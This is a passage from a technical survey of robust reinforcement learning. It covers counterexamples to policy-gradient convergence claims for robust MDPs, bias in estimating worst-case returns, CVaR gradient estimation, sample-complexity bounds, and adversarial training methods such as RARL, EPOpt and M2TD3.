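| $a_2$ | $a_1$ | 3.21 | 0.1 | 3.21 |
| $a_2$ | $a_2$ | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0.505 |

Always taking $a_1$ is optimal, because the agent settles in $s_1$ under model 1 and in $s_2$ under model 2 without passing through $s_+$ again. Always taking $a_2$ is worse, because under model 1 an agent that starts in $s_1$ has to pass through $s_+$ once before settling in $s_2$, which adds $0.45 \times 0.9 = 0.405$ to the cost.

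Now suppose the agent always takes $a_2$ and considers taking $a_1$ in $s_1$ with a small probability $x$. Under model 1 this helps a little, because it delays the visit to $s_+$, and the expected cost falls by about $0.04x$. Under model 2, $s_1$ is the state where the agent would otherwise have stayed for ever. Taking $a_1$ there sends it to $s_2$, and from $s_2$ it goes through $s_+$, so the cost rises by about $7.33x$. For a small probability $y$ of taking $a_1$ in $s_2$, the models swap roles. The change in the worst-case cost is therefore about

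$$\max\{-0.04x + 7.33y,\;\; 7.33x - 0.04y\} \;\ge\; 3.64\,(x+y)$$

since a maximum is never below the average. Every small change makes the worst case worse, so always taking $a_2$ is a strict local optimum, with about five times the lowest possible cost.

To improve, the agent has to make a large change to its behaviour in both states. If it takes $a_1$ with the same probability in both, its worst-case cost rises from 0.505 to 1.11 when that probability is 0.1 and to 1.94 when it is 0.5. At 0.9, the cost is 0.81, which is still higher than 0.505. Neither model causes the problem by itself. If only model 1 were possible, taking $a_1$ in $s_1$ more often would lower the cost all the way to 0.1.

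Suppose the search starts at this policy with $\eta = 0.01$. The models tie, so the algorithm may use either gradient. If it uses model 1's gradient, the probability of $a_1$ in $s_1$ rises to about 0.0002. Model 2 is now the worst, and its gradient returns that probability to zero and raises the probability of $a_1$ in $s_2$ to about 0.0002. Then model 1 is the worst again, and the policy goes back and forth indefinitely. Kitamura and colleagues proved that, for every sufficiently small $\eta$ and any choice of subgradient, no action probability moves more than $3\eta$ from its starting value.

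In an example this small, restarting from a few random policies would probably find the better one. But even rough approximation is NP-hard for a finite list of models, so projected subgradient ascent cannot always find a nearly optimal policy in a polynomial number of updates unless P equals NP.

### The claims that the example overturned

Wang and colleagues had presented their double-loop algorithm as the first general policy gradient method for robust MDPs guaranteed to reach a global optimum. The outer loop was supposed to converge to one given only a compact uncertainty set and a sufficiently accurate solution to the inner problem. *Policy Gradient for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), a follow-up with a fourth author, made a similar claim for softmax policies, which turn a numerical score for each action into a probability. In 2025 Kitamura and a different group of co-authors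 extended the claim to uncertain costs.

All of this work depended on a version of gradient dominance for worst-case cost. The three-state example violates it for every constant $D$, because the policy that always takes $a_2$ is a stationary point with a cost 0.405 above the optimum. Li had already found a strict local optimum in a problem with two models and concluded that gradient dominance fails in general.

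Kitamura and colleagues also found the mistakes in the proofs. Wang and colleagues bounded a policy's excess cost by a positive multiple of the sum of the entries of $-\xi$, where $\xi$ is a subgradient of the worst-case cost. But they had assumed that costs are never negative, so no entry of $\xi$ is negative and the sum is at most zero. Since excess cost is never negative, the bound can hold only if the policy is already optimal.

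The 2025 paper correctly showed that if a policy is not optimal, each tied model by itself has a direction of improvement. It then wrongly assumed that the same must hold for every weighted average of the tied models' gradients. For example, if two models have slopes of 1 and −1, a step of length 1 uphill gains 1 under either model alone, but their average slope is zero, so no step improves the average. An erratum acknowledged the errors in both proofs, but without a counterexample, someone might still have found a correct proof.

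*Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (Li, Kuhn and Sutter, 2023) has the same problem. This is a different Li from the author of the two-model result. The paper claims a complete method for non-rectangular sets that finds a policy within $\epsilon$ of the optimum in order $1/\epsilon^4$ updates. Its proof infers from a small subgradient that the gradient for one of the worst models is also small, which does not follow when several models tie. The paper assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other under every policy and model, which is not true in the three-state example. However, adding a tiny chance of a jump to a random state at every step would satisfy this assumption and leave the trap in place.

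### Two conditions that restore the guarantee

The trap exists because the tied models call for conflicting changes to the policy. Kitamura and colleagues proved that gradient dominance holds, with the same constant $D$ as in an ordinary MDP, if every state is a possible starting state and one of two conditions rules out such conflicts:

- For every policy, there is only one worst transition model. Several reward functions may still tie.
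- For every policy, one of the worst models gives each action in each state a value at least as low as any other worst model does.

If only the reward is uncertain, the condition of a unique transition model always holds. The expected return is then linear in the occupancy measure, so the worst case is concave in it, and the only obstacle is the change of variables from occupancies to action probabilities. Maximising the lowest of several groups' rewards therefore creates no traps of this kind if the policy is a table of action probabilities. The theorem does not cover policies represented by neural networks.

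Uniqueness is a strong requirement when the transition model is uncertain. Li proved that if a finite list of models has a unique worst member for every policy, that member is the same for all policies, so the robust problem is an ordinary MDP. This is because one can change any policy gradually into any other, and if the worst model changed along the way, two models would tie for worst at the switch. A designer can force uniqueness for a convex set by adding a large enough penalty on the squared distance between nature's model and the estimate, but this changes the objective and makes the worst case less severe.

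The condition on action values holds for sa-rectangular sets, because nature can make each action as bad as possible independently of the others. It also holds for sets with independently chosen shared factors if the reward depends only on the state and action. In both cases, an action that is an improvement under the model with the lowest values is also an improvement under all the tied models.

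When either condition holds, the number of updates needed to come within $\epsilon$ of the optimum is at most of order

$$\frac{|A|^4\,|S|^2}{\epsilon^4\,(\min_s p_0(s))^4\,(1-\gamma)^{18}}$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. Halving the permitted error multiplies this bound by 16, whereas for an ordinary MDP the number of updates grows only as $1/\epsilon$. Nobody knows whether the power of 4 is necessary. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the last factor is $10^{18}$, so the bound is no guide to running times. Where robust value iteration applies, its guarantee is far better.

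Neither condition covers s-rectangular sets in general, since nature may be able to make one action worse only by making another better. Kitamura and colleagues list this case as an open problem but conjecture that gradient dominance holds, and they give an s-rectangular example that satisfies it but neither of the conditions. Li had sketched a possible proof for convex s-rectangular sets. The idea is to shrink the set slightly so that its boundary is curved everywhere, which makes the worst model unique, and then let the shrinkage go to zero. This argument would not cover non-convex sets.

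### What remains for non-rectangular sets

Without gradient dominance, Li and colleagues still guarantee that their algorithm approaches a stationary point, at the rate of $T^{-1/4}$ given earlier. Even this guarantee requires computing the worst-case return accurately for every policy the algorithm visits, and they give two methods for doing so.

The first is a random search for the worst model. At each step it moves the model's parameters along nature's gradient, adds random noise, and projects the result back into the uncertainty set. The noise lets the search escape local optima, so on average it gets within any chosen error of the true worst case. But the number of steps in the guarantee grows exponentially with the number of unknown parameters, as expected for an NP-hard problem.

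The other method uses no noise and needs a number of steps of order $1/\epsilon^2$. It may stop at a model that is not the worst. The error in the worst-case return is at most

$$\delta_d\,(2\epsilon + \delta_{\mathcal{P}})$$

where $\delta_{\mathcal{P}}$ measures how far the set is from being rectangular. It is the most that nature could gain, according to the gradient, from choosing separately in each state. The factor $\delta_d$ is the largest ratio between the occupancies of a state under two different models. For an s-rectangular set $\delta_{\mathcal{P}}$ is zero, and the method can come as close to the worst case as the user wants.

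Li and colleagues compared the noisy search with the other method on a grid of 25 cells, for a policy that moves at random. For small non-rectangular sets, the noisy search found models with a higher cost, so the other method had evidently stopped too early. On grids of four cells, the difference reached 80%. The noisy search took about 5 to 7 minutes to evaluate this one policy, and the other method took 8 to 33. The noisy search ran for only 100 steps, so its results here are good estimates without a certificate.

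Bad local optima also do not always appear in practice. When Li and colleagues applied the full algorithm to a machine-maintenance problem with ten states and five unknown parameters, the resulting policies had costs close to 5.98, the lowest possible under the true model. An older approximate method did almost as well, with costs that differed by at most 0.5%.

Later work has mostly restricted the uncertainty set or changed the objective. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (Wang and Si, 2026) describes several examples. Kumar and colleagues studied a family of uncertainty sets with a shared error budget and found that, when the budget uses the L1 distance, a policy's worst-case return can be computed in polynomial time. Satheesh and colleagues gave efficiency guarantees for more general kinds of policy.

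Wang and Si avoid searching over memoryless policies by replacing the discounted return with the long-run average reward per step and letting the agent learn which model it faces. They define regret as the total shortfall from the best average reward under the true model. If a policy's regret grows more slowly than the number of steps under every model in the set, its shortfall per step goes to zero. In the long run, the policy then does as well as one designed for the true model, so it is also optimal in the worst case, whatever the shape of the set. Such policies exist if, roughly, the agent can recover from any early mistake.

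An agent that keeps exploring performs poorly at the start and can fall further and further behind in total reward. Wang and Si limit this loss with a policy that works in stages. In each stage the agent follows the best policy for the model whose best achievable average reward is lowest, while a statistical test checks whether the observed transitions fit that model. If they do not, the agent switches to a learning algorithm for the rest of the stage. Its expected total reward then never falls more than a fixed amount below what the worst-case average would give over the same number of steps. The method does not carry over to discounted returns, because at $\gamma = 0.9$ the first 22 steps carry 90% of the total weight, so the agent has little time to learn.

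## Estimating a worst case from sampled trajectories

The gradient methods of the previous section require a policy's exact expected return under each model. An agent that learns from experience has only sampled trajectories, which give a much better estimate of an average than of a worst case.

### Why an estimated minimum is too low

We estimate an expected return by running the policy $n$ times and averaging the returns. This estimate is unbiased, so its errors average to zero over many repetitions. Its standard error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. If single returns have a standard deviation of 100, 100 trajectories give a standard error of 10.

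Now take the best mixture of policies A and B from earlier, which has an expected return of 50 under both models. Suppose we estimate each of these returns separately, with independent normal errors of standard deviation 10. The natural estimate of the worst-case return is the lower of the two averages, $X$ and $Y$:

$$\min(X,Y) = \frac{X+Y}{2} - \frac{|X-Y|}{2}$$

The first term is 50 on average. The difference $X-Y$ is normal with mean zero and standard deviation $10\sqrt{2}$, so its absolute value averages $\sqrt{2/\pi} \times 10\sqrt{2} \approx 11.3$. Half of this is subtracted from the first term, so the estimate averages $50 - 5.6 = 44.4$, although the true worst case is 50. Using four times as many trajectories only halves the bias. With ten models that all have an expected return of 50, the average estimate falls to 34.6.

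The bias almost disappears if one model is clearly the worst. If the true returns are 50 and 80, the average estimate of the worst-case return is 49.9. But max-min optimisation tends to produce ties, because raising the return under the worst model often lowers it under another until the two are equal. The bias is therefore often large at the optimal policy.

A second batch of trajectories removes the downward bias. We use the first batch only to pick the model with the lower average, and the second to estimate the return under that model. In the example, this gives 50 on average. If we sometimes pick the wrong model, the estimate is too high on average, because every other model has a return at least as high as the worst one.

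### Choosing the policy with the highest estimate

An optimiser also compares policies and keeps the one with the highest estimated worst case. This favours policies whose errors happened to be positive, so it adds an upward bias. Suppose every policy has a true return of 50 under both models, and all the errors are independent:

| Policies compared | Average of the highest estimated worst case |
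|---|---|
| 1 | 44.4 |
| 2 | 49.0 |
| 10 | 56.7 |

With two policies, the biases nearly cancel by coincidence. With ten policies, the designer expects a guarantee of 56.7 but gets 50. Choosing by ordinary expected return also introduces selection bias, but there is no minimum to offset it, so the highest of ten such averages would be 65.4.

Estimating the chosen policy's worst case from fresh trajectories removes the selection bias but not the bias from taking a minimum. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Yang, Chen and Chi, 2026) handles selection by subtracting a penalty from each candidate's estimate. The penalties are large enough that, with high probability, every candidate's true worst case is at or above its reduced estimate. The algorithm picks the candidate with the highest reduced estimate, and the bound still applies to that candidate because it holds for all candidates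 at once.

### Sampling from the wrong model

These calculations assume that the agent can collect trajectories under every model. But usually all its data come from the nominal model, which describes the environment where it trains. The objective depends on the worst model in a set around the nominal one, and the agent may never encounter that worst model.

If the designer has a simulator with adjustable settings, the agent can practise under other models. A robot's designer, for example, might run each policy at ten levels of friction. But six unknown quantities at ten levels each give a million combinations, and every extra combination makes the estimated minimum more biased. The simulator must also be accurate at settings for which the designer may have no real data.

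Reweighting needs only nominal trajectories. To estimate the expected return under another model $P$, we multiply the return of each trajectory by

$$w = \prod_t \frac{P(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})}{P^0(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})}$$

where $P^0$ is the nominal model. The policy's own probabilities cancel, because they are the same under both models. In the three-state example, suppose the data come from $p = 0.8$ and we want the return of always taking $a_1$ when $p = 0.3$. Each visit to G multiplies the weight by $0.3/0.8 = 0.375$ and each visit to B by $0.7/0.2 = 3.5$. Over four steps the weighted returns average 0.489, which is correct.

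With reweighting, a few trajectories soon carry nearly all the weight. The average squared weight grows by a factor of 2.56 with each visit, so after ten visits it is about 12,000. By a common rule of thumb, 12,000 reweighted trajectories are worth about one trajectory from the target model. Computing the weights also requires the nominal probabilities, which the agent may not know. And if a transition is impossible under the nominal model, the sample contains no trajectories with that transition to reweight.

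For sa-rectangular sets there is a third method, which avoids naming the worst model at all. Each robust backup needs only the lowest expected next-state value, and a dual formula gives this as a maximum over a single number. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, use such a formula for the total variation (TV) distance, which is half the L1 distance:

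$$\min_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \mathbb{E}_p[V] = \max_z \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_{P^0}\big[\min(V,z)\big] - \sigma\,\big(z - \min_{s'} V(s')\big) \Big\}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the largest permitted distance from the nominal model, and $z$ ranges from the lowest state value to the highest. In the earlier example with next states worth 10, 6 and 0, moving 0.1 of probability lowered the average from 6.8 to 5.8. The formula gives the same answer at $z = 10$, since $6.8 - 0.1 \times 10 = 5.8$.

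Another common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(p/P^0)$ under $p$. If it may be at most $\delta$, the lowest expected value is

$$\max_{\lambda \ge 0} \Big\{ -\lambda \log \mathbb{E}_{P^0}\big[e^{-V/\lambda}\big] - \lambda\delta \Big\}$$

The expectations in both formulas are under the nominal model, so samples from that model are enough to estimate them. The estimated worst-case return tends to be too high because the formula takes a maximum over noisy estimates. Minimising over separately sampled models tends to make it too low.

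The TV formula is hard to estimate from samples because it contains the lowest value of any state, including states the agent has never visited. The KL formula is hard to estimate when $\lambda$ is small, because almost all of the average of $e^{-V/\lambda}$ then comes from the worst next states, so missing one rare bad state can change the answer greatly.

### The cost of estimating a tail

CVaR concerns a single known model, so the agent can sample from the right one. The difficulty is that most of the samples are of no use. The basic gradient estimate from $N$ trajectories is

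$$\frac{1}{\alpha N} \sum_{i:\,R_i \le q} (R_i - q)\, \nabla \log \pi(\omega_i)$$

where $q$ is the estimated return at the boundary of the worst fraction $\alpha$, and $\nabla \log \pi(\omega_i)$ is the direction that makes the actions in trajectory $i$ more likely. At $\alpha = 0.05$ only one trajectory in twenty enters the sum. A batch of 1,000 contributes 50, and *Return Capping* (2025) names this waste as the main problem with the method. Getting 1,000 useful trajectories takes 20,000 runs.

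Small batches also make the tail look better than it is. If returns are normal with mean 60 and standard deviation 20, the true CVaR at 5% is 18.7. With twenty trajectories, the worst 5% is the single lowest return, which averages 22.7.

Early in training, the gradient estimate can be zero. If an untrained agent in a maze usually fails to reach the exit, the worst 5% of returns are all the same. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) explains that each of these returns then equals $q$, so every term in the estimate is zero. The agent could learn from the few runs that reached the exit, but they are not in the tail, so they don't contribute to the gradient.

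*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and colleagues, 2022) starts with $\alpha = 1$, where every trajectory counts, and lowers it gradually. It also samples dangerous conditions more often and weights the trajectories to correct for this. For example, if 5% of real drives are on ice, a simulator could make half of its drives icy, giving each icy drive a weight of 0.1 and each dry one a weight of 1.9. Sampling this way requires control over the conditions. According to *Return Capping*, lowering $\alpha$ gradually can also leave the policy stuck near the best policy for expected return if the best policy for CVaR is very different.

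*Return Capping* lowers high returns to a cap $z$ instead of discarding them, so every trajectory enters the estimate. With the right cap, maximising the average capped return also maximises CVaR. This follows from the general definition of CVaR, because $\min(R,z) = z - (z-R)^+$. The right cap is the tail boundary of the optimal policy, which nobody knows in advance. If the cap is instead the boundary of a policy that nearly always fails, successes and failures again receive the same capped return.

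A different fix is to learn the whole distribution of returns and read the tail off it. Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov (2019), in *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*, trained a neural network to predict the mean and variance of the return for each state and action. If returns are normal, then

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \text{mean} - \frac{\varphi(z_\alpha)}{\alpha} \times \text{standard deviation}$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $z_\alpha$ is the point with probability $\alpha$ below it. At $\alpha = 0.05$ the multiplier is 2.06. (The paper prints $\varphi(\alpha)/\Phi(\alpha)$, with $\Phi$ the cumulative distribution, which would give only 0.77.) In two simulated driving tasks, a left turn across traffic and a motorway merge, policies trained for a lower $\alpha$ had fewer collisions and took longer. Raising the penalty for a collision from 50 to 1,000 had worked less well,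 because the cars often did not attempt the manoeuvre.

Every trajectory now contributes to the estimate of the tail, but that estimate depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. The risky policy from earlier, which returns −200 one time in a hundred, has a mean of 94.6 and a standard deviation of 31.9. The normal formula gives a CVaR of 29 at 5% and 10 at 1%, while the true values are −8 and −200. A more flexible distribution could fit better, but fitting it would still require data from the rare runs that return −200.

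### How many samples a robust policy needs

Researchers usually compare sampling costs by assuming a generative model, a simulator that draws a next state from the nominal model for any state and action. The question is how many draws an algorithm needs to find a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best worst-case return from every state. The formulas below leave out constants and logarithms, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. For an ordinary MDP with $S$ states and $A$ actions the answer is

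$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2}$$

This limit is now settled, as *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts. Shi and colleagues found in 2023 that robustness can make the number smaller or larger, depending on how the designer measures distance between models. For TV sets it is

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2}\,\min\Big\{\frac{1}{1-\gamma},\,\frac{1}{\sigma}\Big\}$$

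which is never more than for an ordinary MDP. The reason is that nature can send the agent to the worst state with probability $\sigma$ at every step, wherever it is. Good and bad states therefore differ less in value, by at most $1/(1-\gamma(1-\sigma))$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\sigma = 0.5$ this is 1.8, compared with up to 10 in an ordinary MDP, so errors in the transition probabilities matter less. An error of $\epsilon$ is also a larger share of that smaller range, which makes the comparison a little flattering to robustness.

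The $\chi^2$ divergence, the sum of $(p-P^0)^2/P^0$ over next states, has the opposite effect. Shi and colleagues' algorithm needs at most

$$\frac{SA\,(1+\sigma)}{(1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2}$$

draws, and their lower bound matches this when $\sigma$ is about 1. The extra cost comes from rare events. With two possible next states and $\sigma = 1$, nature can raise a probability of 0.01 to 0.11, or one of 0.02 to 0.16. An error of 0.01 in the estimate therefore becomes an error of 0.05 in the worst case, whereas with a TV set it would stay at 0.01.

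For KL sets, the best bound until recently was $SA/(p_{\min}(1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2)$, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest non-zero nominal probability. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, improved this in November 2026. For $\delta$ below 1 their algorithm needs

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2}\Big(1 + \min\Big\{e^{\delta/p_{\min}},\, \frac{\sqrt{\delta}}{p_{\min}}\Big\} + \frac{\sqrt{\delta}}{1-\gamma}\Big)$$

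The table compares the formulas at $\gamma = 0.9$, again without constants.

| Uncertainty set | Draws relative to an ordinary MDP |
|---|---|
| TV, σ = 0.5 | 0.2 |
| χ², σ = 1 | 20 |
| KL, δ = 0.5, smallest probability 0.01 | between 8 and 79 (earlier upper bound: 1,000) |

The range for KL is the remaining gap between the new upper and lower bounds. The gap closes once $\delta$ reaches $\log(1/p_{\min})$, or 4.6 here. Nature can then put all the probability on any possible next state, so the problem becomes the worst-path problem, with the sample complexity given earlier.

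The favourable result for TV sets depends on giving every state-action pair the same $\sigma$. Yang and colleagues let some pairs have a smaller one, and used average reward per step instead of discounted return. The cost then depends on the bias span $H$, which measures how much total reward a good starting state is worth over a bad one. If the span is the same for the nominal and the robust problem, the number of draws is

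$$\frac{SA}{\epsilon^2}\,\big(H + \sigma H^2\big)$$

when $\epsilon$ is small compared with $\sigma H$, and no algorithm can do better. An ordinary MDP needs only the first term. With $H = 20$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, robustness triples the cost. A likely explanation is that nature can no longer send the agent to the worst state from everywhere, so the differences in value remain large.

The saving can reappear with several agents. *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Jiao and Li, 2024) studies games in which nature chooses the next state freely with probability $R$. For games of $H$ steps, the paper's bound on the number of samples contains the factor $\min\{H, 1/R\}$, which again falls as nature gets stronger, once $R$ exceeds $1/H$.

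The entropic risk measure made step-by-step planning easy, but learning with it can take many samples. When it is applied at every step, the best known upper bound on the number of samples has an exponential factor, and *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the lower bounds contain the same factor.

### Learning only by interaction

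Without a generative model, the agent sees only the states it reaches in the training environment. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) proved in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* that this can make learning impossible, even with two states. In their example, each run starts in a good state, and in training the agent always stays there. Under the worst model in a total variation (TV) uncertainty set, it falls with probability $\sigma$ into a bad state, where one of two actions is more likely to lead back. The agent never sees the bad state in training, so it can only guess which action that is.

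Suppose $\sigma = 0.1$, and the two actions lead back with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. In a three-step run, the wrong guess lowers the worst-case return by $0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.06$. Even a million training runs would not improve the guess. With a generative model the problem is easy, because the agent can sample transitions from the bad state directly.

Lu and colleagues also found a condition that makes learning possible for TV sets: some state must have a worst-case return of zero even under the best policy. A robot that has fallen over and cannot get up is in such a state. The lowest value in the dual formula is then known to be zero, and the agent does not have to find it. For runs of $H$ steps, their algorithm needs on the order of

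$$\min\Big\{H,\frac{1}{\sigma}\Big\}\,\frac{H^2SA}{\epsilon^2}$$

samples.

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, replaced this condition with a measure of how badly the training data fit the objective. The measure, $C$, is the largest ratio, over all policies, states and time steps, of how often a policy visits a state under its worst model to how often it does so under the nominal one. For TV sets their algorithm needs about $C S^3 A H^4/\epsilon^2$ runs. They also proved that on some problems any algorithm's total shortfall in worst-case return over $K$ runs must grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{CK}$, so the dependence on $C$ is unavoidable. In their hardest examples $C$ is $2^{2A}$, which is about a million with ten actions.

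Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, claim to need no such measure for $\chi^2$ and KL sets because rarely visited states do not affect them. Their bound for $\chi^2$ sets, $H^5(1+\sigma)SA/\epsilon^2$, conflicts with He and colleagues' lower bound, and a simple example suggests that the lower bound is right.

Suppose a fair coin decides at each of 100 steps whether the run continues or moves to a safe state, which gives a reward of 1 at every later step. If the run continues all 100 times, the agent must choose between two actions, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. In training, the agent reaches this choice with a probability of about $10^{-30}$. But a $\chi^2$ set with $\sigma = 1$ allows the probability of continuing at each step to rise from 1/2 to 1, so under the worst model the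 agent always reaches the choice and its entire return depends on the action it picks. A number of training runs polynomial in the horizon $H$ is therefore too small to reveal the right action.

Dong and colleagues published an earlier positive result, but Lu and colleagues and He and colleagues both report essential flaws in its proofs. The example does not contradict Ghosh and colleagues' bound for KL sets, which contains the factor $e^{2H^2}$, already about $10^{87}$ for runs of ten steps ($H = 10$).

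## Training deep policies against an adversary

The state of a walking robot is a list of joint angles and velocities, so no table can hold a value for every state. Researchers instead use a neural network as the policy and train it in a simulator with adjustable settings, such as the mass of the robot's torso or the friction of the floor. Each combination of settings is a model, and the combinations within the permitted ranges make up the uncertainty set.

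In max-min training, one learner adjusts the policy network to raise the return, while a second, the adversary, searches for the settings or disturbances that lower it most. The adversary takes the place of nature, but it has to learn which model is worst and may not find it, so training can overestimate the worst-case return.

The main alternative, domain randomisation, needs no second learner. It draws the settings at random before each episode and maximises the average return over them.

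### Why the two learners may not settle

Suppose the agent chooses a number $x$ to raise $f(x,y) = xy$, and the adversary chooses $y$ to lower it. If $x$ is not zero, the adversary can make the product negative, so the max-min choice is $x = 0$. The matching choice for the adversary is $y = 0$. Now let both take a gradient step of size $\eta$ at the same time:

$$x' = x + \eta y, \qquad y' = y - \eta x$$

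Squaring and adding gives

$$x'^2 + y'^2 = (1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2)$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, every step multiplies the distance from the solution by $\sqrt{1.01}$, so the distance grows by about 64% in 100 steps. The combined step is always at right angles to the direction of the solution, so the pair spirals outwards.

If the learners take turns, the adversary responds to the new $x$, so $y' = y - \eta x'$. The quantity $x^2 + y^2 + \eta xy$ then stays constant, so the pair no longer drifts away from the solution but never converges to it. With $\eta = 0.1$, it circles the solution about once every 63 rounds.

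Training each learner to completion before switching does not help. With policies A and B from earlier, the adversary chooses model 2 against A, the agent switches to B, the adversary switches to model 1, and the agent returns to A. This cycle repeats, so training never finds the mixture of A and B that guarantees an expected return of 50.

It can even diverge on a function with a well-behaved solution. Tanabe, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method*, give the example

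$$f(x,y) = y^2 - x^2 + \alpha xy$$

The best $x$ for a given $y$ is $\alpha y/2$, and the best reply to that $x$ is $-\alpha x/2$. If $\alpha$ is above 2, these replies keep getting larger. At $\alpha = 3$, each round multiplies their size by 2.25. Small simultaneous gradient steps still converge here. With $\eta = 0.1$, each step multiplies the distance from the solution by about 0.85, because the squared terms, which the plain product $xy$ lacks, pull both numbers back towards zero.

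### Two methods from 2017

Pinto and colleagues' robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) makes the adversary a second policy, which pushes the robot during the run. For a one-legged hopping robot, it applies a force to the foot. Training alternates between two phases:

1. Hold the adversary fixed and train the robot's policy to raise the return.
2. Hold the policy fixed and train the adversary to lower the return.

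The adversary can choose a new force at every step, so RARL approximates the problem in which nature chooses anew in each state. This is more pessimistic than necessary if the real error is constant, such as a wrong value for the robot's mass. RARL also has the problems of alternating updates. Tanabe and colleagues point out that the policy's value estimates do not take the adversary's choice as an input, so they become outdated whenever the adversary changes.

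EPOpt, by Rajeswaran and colleagues, runs the policy under randomly drawn settings instead of training an adversary. *User-Oriented Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes it as optimising "the worst few collected trajectories". For example, it might run 200 episodes and update the policy using only the 20 with the lowest returns. The objective is CVaR over a collection of models. When trajectories from the real robot arrive, EPOpt adjusts the distribution of settings to fit them.

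EPOpt's score depends on how likely each setting is, and a bad setting that is never sampled has no effect on it. The worst few trajectories may also include unlucky runs under ordinary settings. The method also discards most of its data, which is the same reason CVaR takes many samples to estimate.

Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2025), in *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, reduce this waste by generating bad trajectories on purpose. They use data from the environment to train a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a complete trajectory in many small steps. During generation they push each step towards lower returns, and the policy then learns from the results. Keeping only the worst fraction of trajectories would require knowing where that fraction begins, so they instead weight a trajectory with return $R$ by $e^{-cR}$ and tune $c$ to stay within CVaR's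 limit on the weights. The method did better than existing robust methods when they changed the physics of simulated robots. However, the policy depends on the learned model being accurate for rare trajectories, for which it has the least data.

### M2TD3

Tanabe and colleagues' method, M2TD3, searches for the worst constant simulator settings. It extends TD3, a standard algorithm that trains a policy network, the actor, together with a critic that estimates the policy's action values, $Q(s,a)$. In M2TD3 the critic also takes the simulator's settings $\omega$ as an input, so it estimates $Q(s,a,\omega)$ and does not go out of date when the adversary changes the settings.

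The adversary is a list of five candidates for the worst settings. Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw settings for the next episode, at random at first and later mostly near the candidates. Run the policy with some added noise and store each transition together with its settings.
2. Update the critic so that $Q(s,a,\omega)$ moves towards $r + \gamma Q(s',a',\omega)$, where $a'$ is the policy's action in the next state.
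3. For a batch of stored states, compute the average $Q$ of the policy's actions under each candidate, and pick the candidate with the lowest average.
4. Take a gradient step that raises this average by changing the policy and, at the same time, one that lowers it by changing the chosen candidate.
5. Replace any candidate that has come too close to another or is rarely the worst.

Several candidates are necessary because the search for the worst settings can get stuck in a local minimum. A single candidate would also have to jump back and forth between two models when they tie for the lowest return. In a test on a pendulum with a pole of unknown mass, the worst-case return was 577 with one candidate, 822 with five and 907 with ten.

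M2TD3 approximates the worst-case return by averaging the critic's estimates over states from runs under many different settings, so a state that the robot reaches only under the worst settings may count for too little. The policy is deterministic and has no memory, so it cannot gain from randomising or from working out the settings during the run. Like the exact subgradient methods, M2TD3 is not guaranteed to find a good policy.

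### Where randomised training had the better worst case

Tanabe and colleagues tested M2TD3 on 19 tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The tasks used six simulated systems, such as a four-legged "ant", with one to three unknown masses or friction values. They trained each method ten times per task, for two to five million steps. They then tested ten values of each unknown, for up to 1,000 combinations, and averaged the return over 30 runs of each combination. The lowest of these averages is the worst-case return in the table.

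| Task | Worst case: M2TD3 | Worst case: softened M2TD3 | Worst case: randomised | Average: M2TD3 | Average: randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, two unknown masses | 4,130 | 3,920 | 1,640 | 5,440 | 6,320 |
| Pendulum, unknown pole mass | 822 | 653 | 318 | 966 | 932 |
| HalfCheetah, friction 0.1 to 4 | 3,140 | 3,240 | 3,190 | 3,890 | 5,930 |
| HalfCheetah, friction 0.1 to 3 | 5,270 | 5,070 | 6,760 | 6,000 | 8,110 |

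M2TD3 had a higher worst-case return than domain randomisation on 13 of the 19 tasks. Domain randomisation had the higher average return, also on 13 tasks. RARL did poorly. Tanabe and colleagues built RARL and a version of their own method on an older algorithm, DDPG, to separate the effect of the training scheme from that of TD3. The DDPG version of their method had a higher worst-case return than RARL on all 19 tasks.

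On the other six tasks, domain randomisation had the higher worst-case return, although it does not optimise for it. No policy can have a higher worst-case return than an exact solution to the max-min problem, so M2TD3 must have missed the optimum wherever this difference is real. The difference is smaller than its standard error on four of the six tasks, but about seven standard errors on HalfCheetah with the narrower friction range.

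Tanabe and colleagues attribute the result to the difficulty of max-min optimisation, which they say is generally less stable than optimising an average. If the uncertainty set is small and the return varies little across it, raising the average also raises the minimum, so the more reliable method achieves a higher worst-case return.

SoftM2TD3, a softened variant of M2TD3, maximises a weighted average over the five candidates, weighting each by the share of recent updates in which it was the worst. Early in training the weights are nearly equal, as in domain randomisation, and later they shift to the worst candidates. SoftM2TD3 had a higher worst-case return than domain randomisation on 15 tasks, but it beat M2TD3 on only nine.

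### Solving a sequence of fixed-model problems

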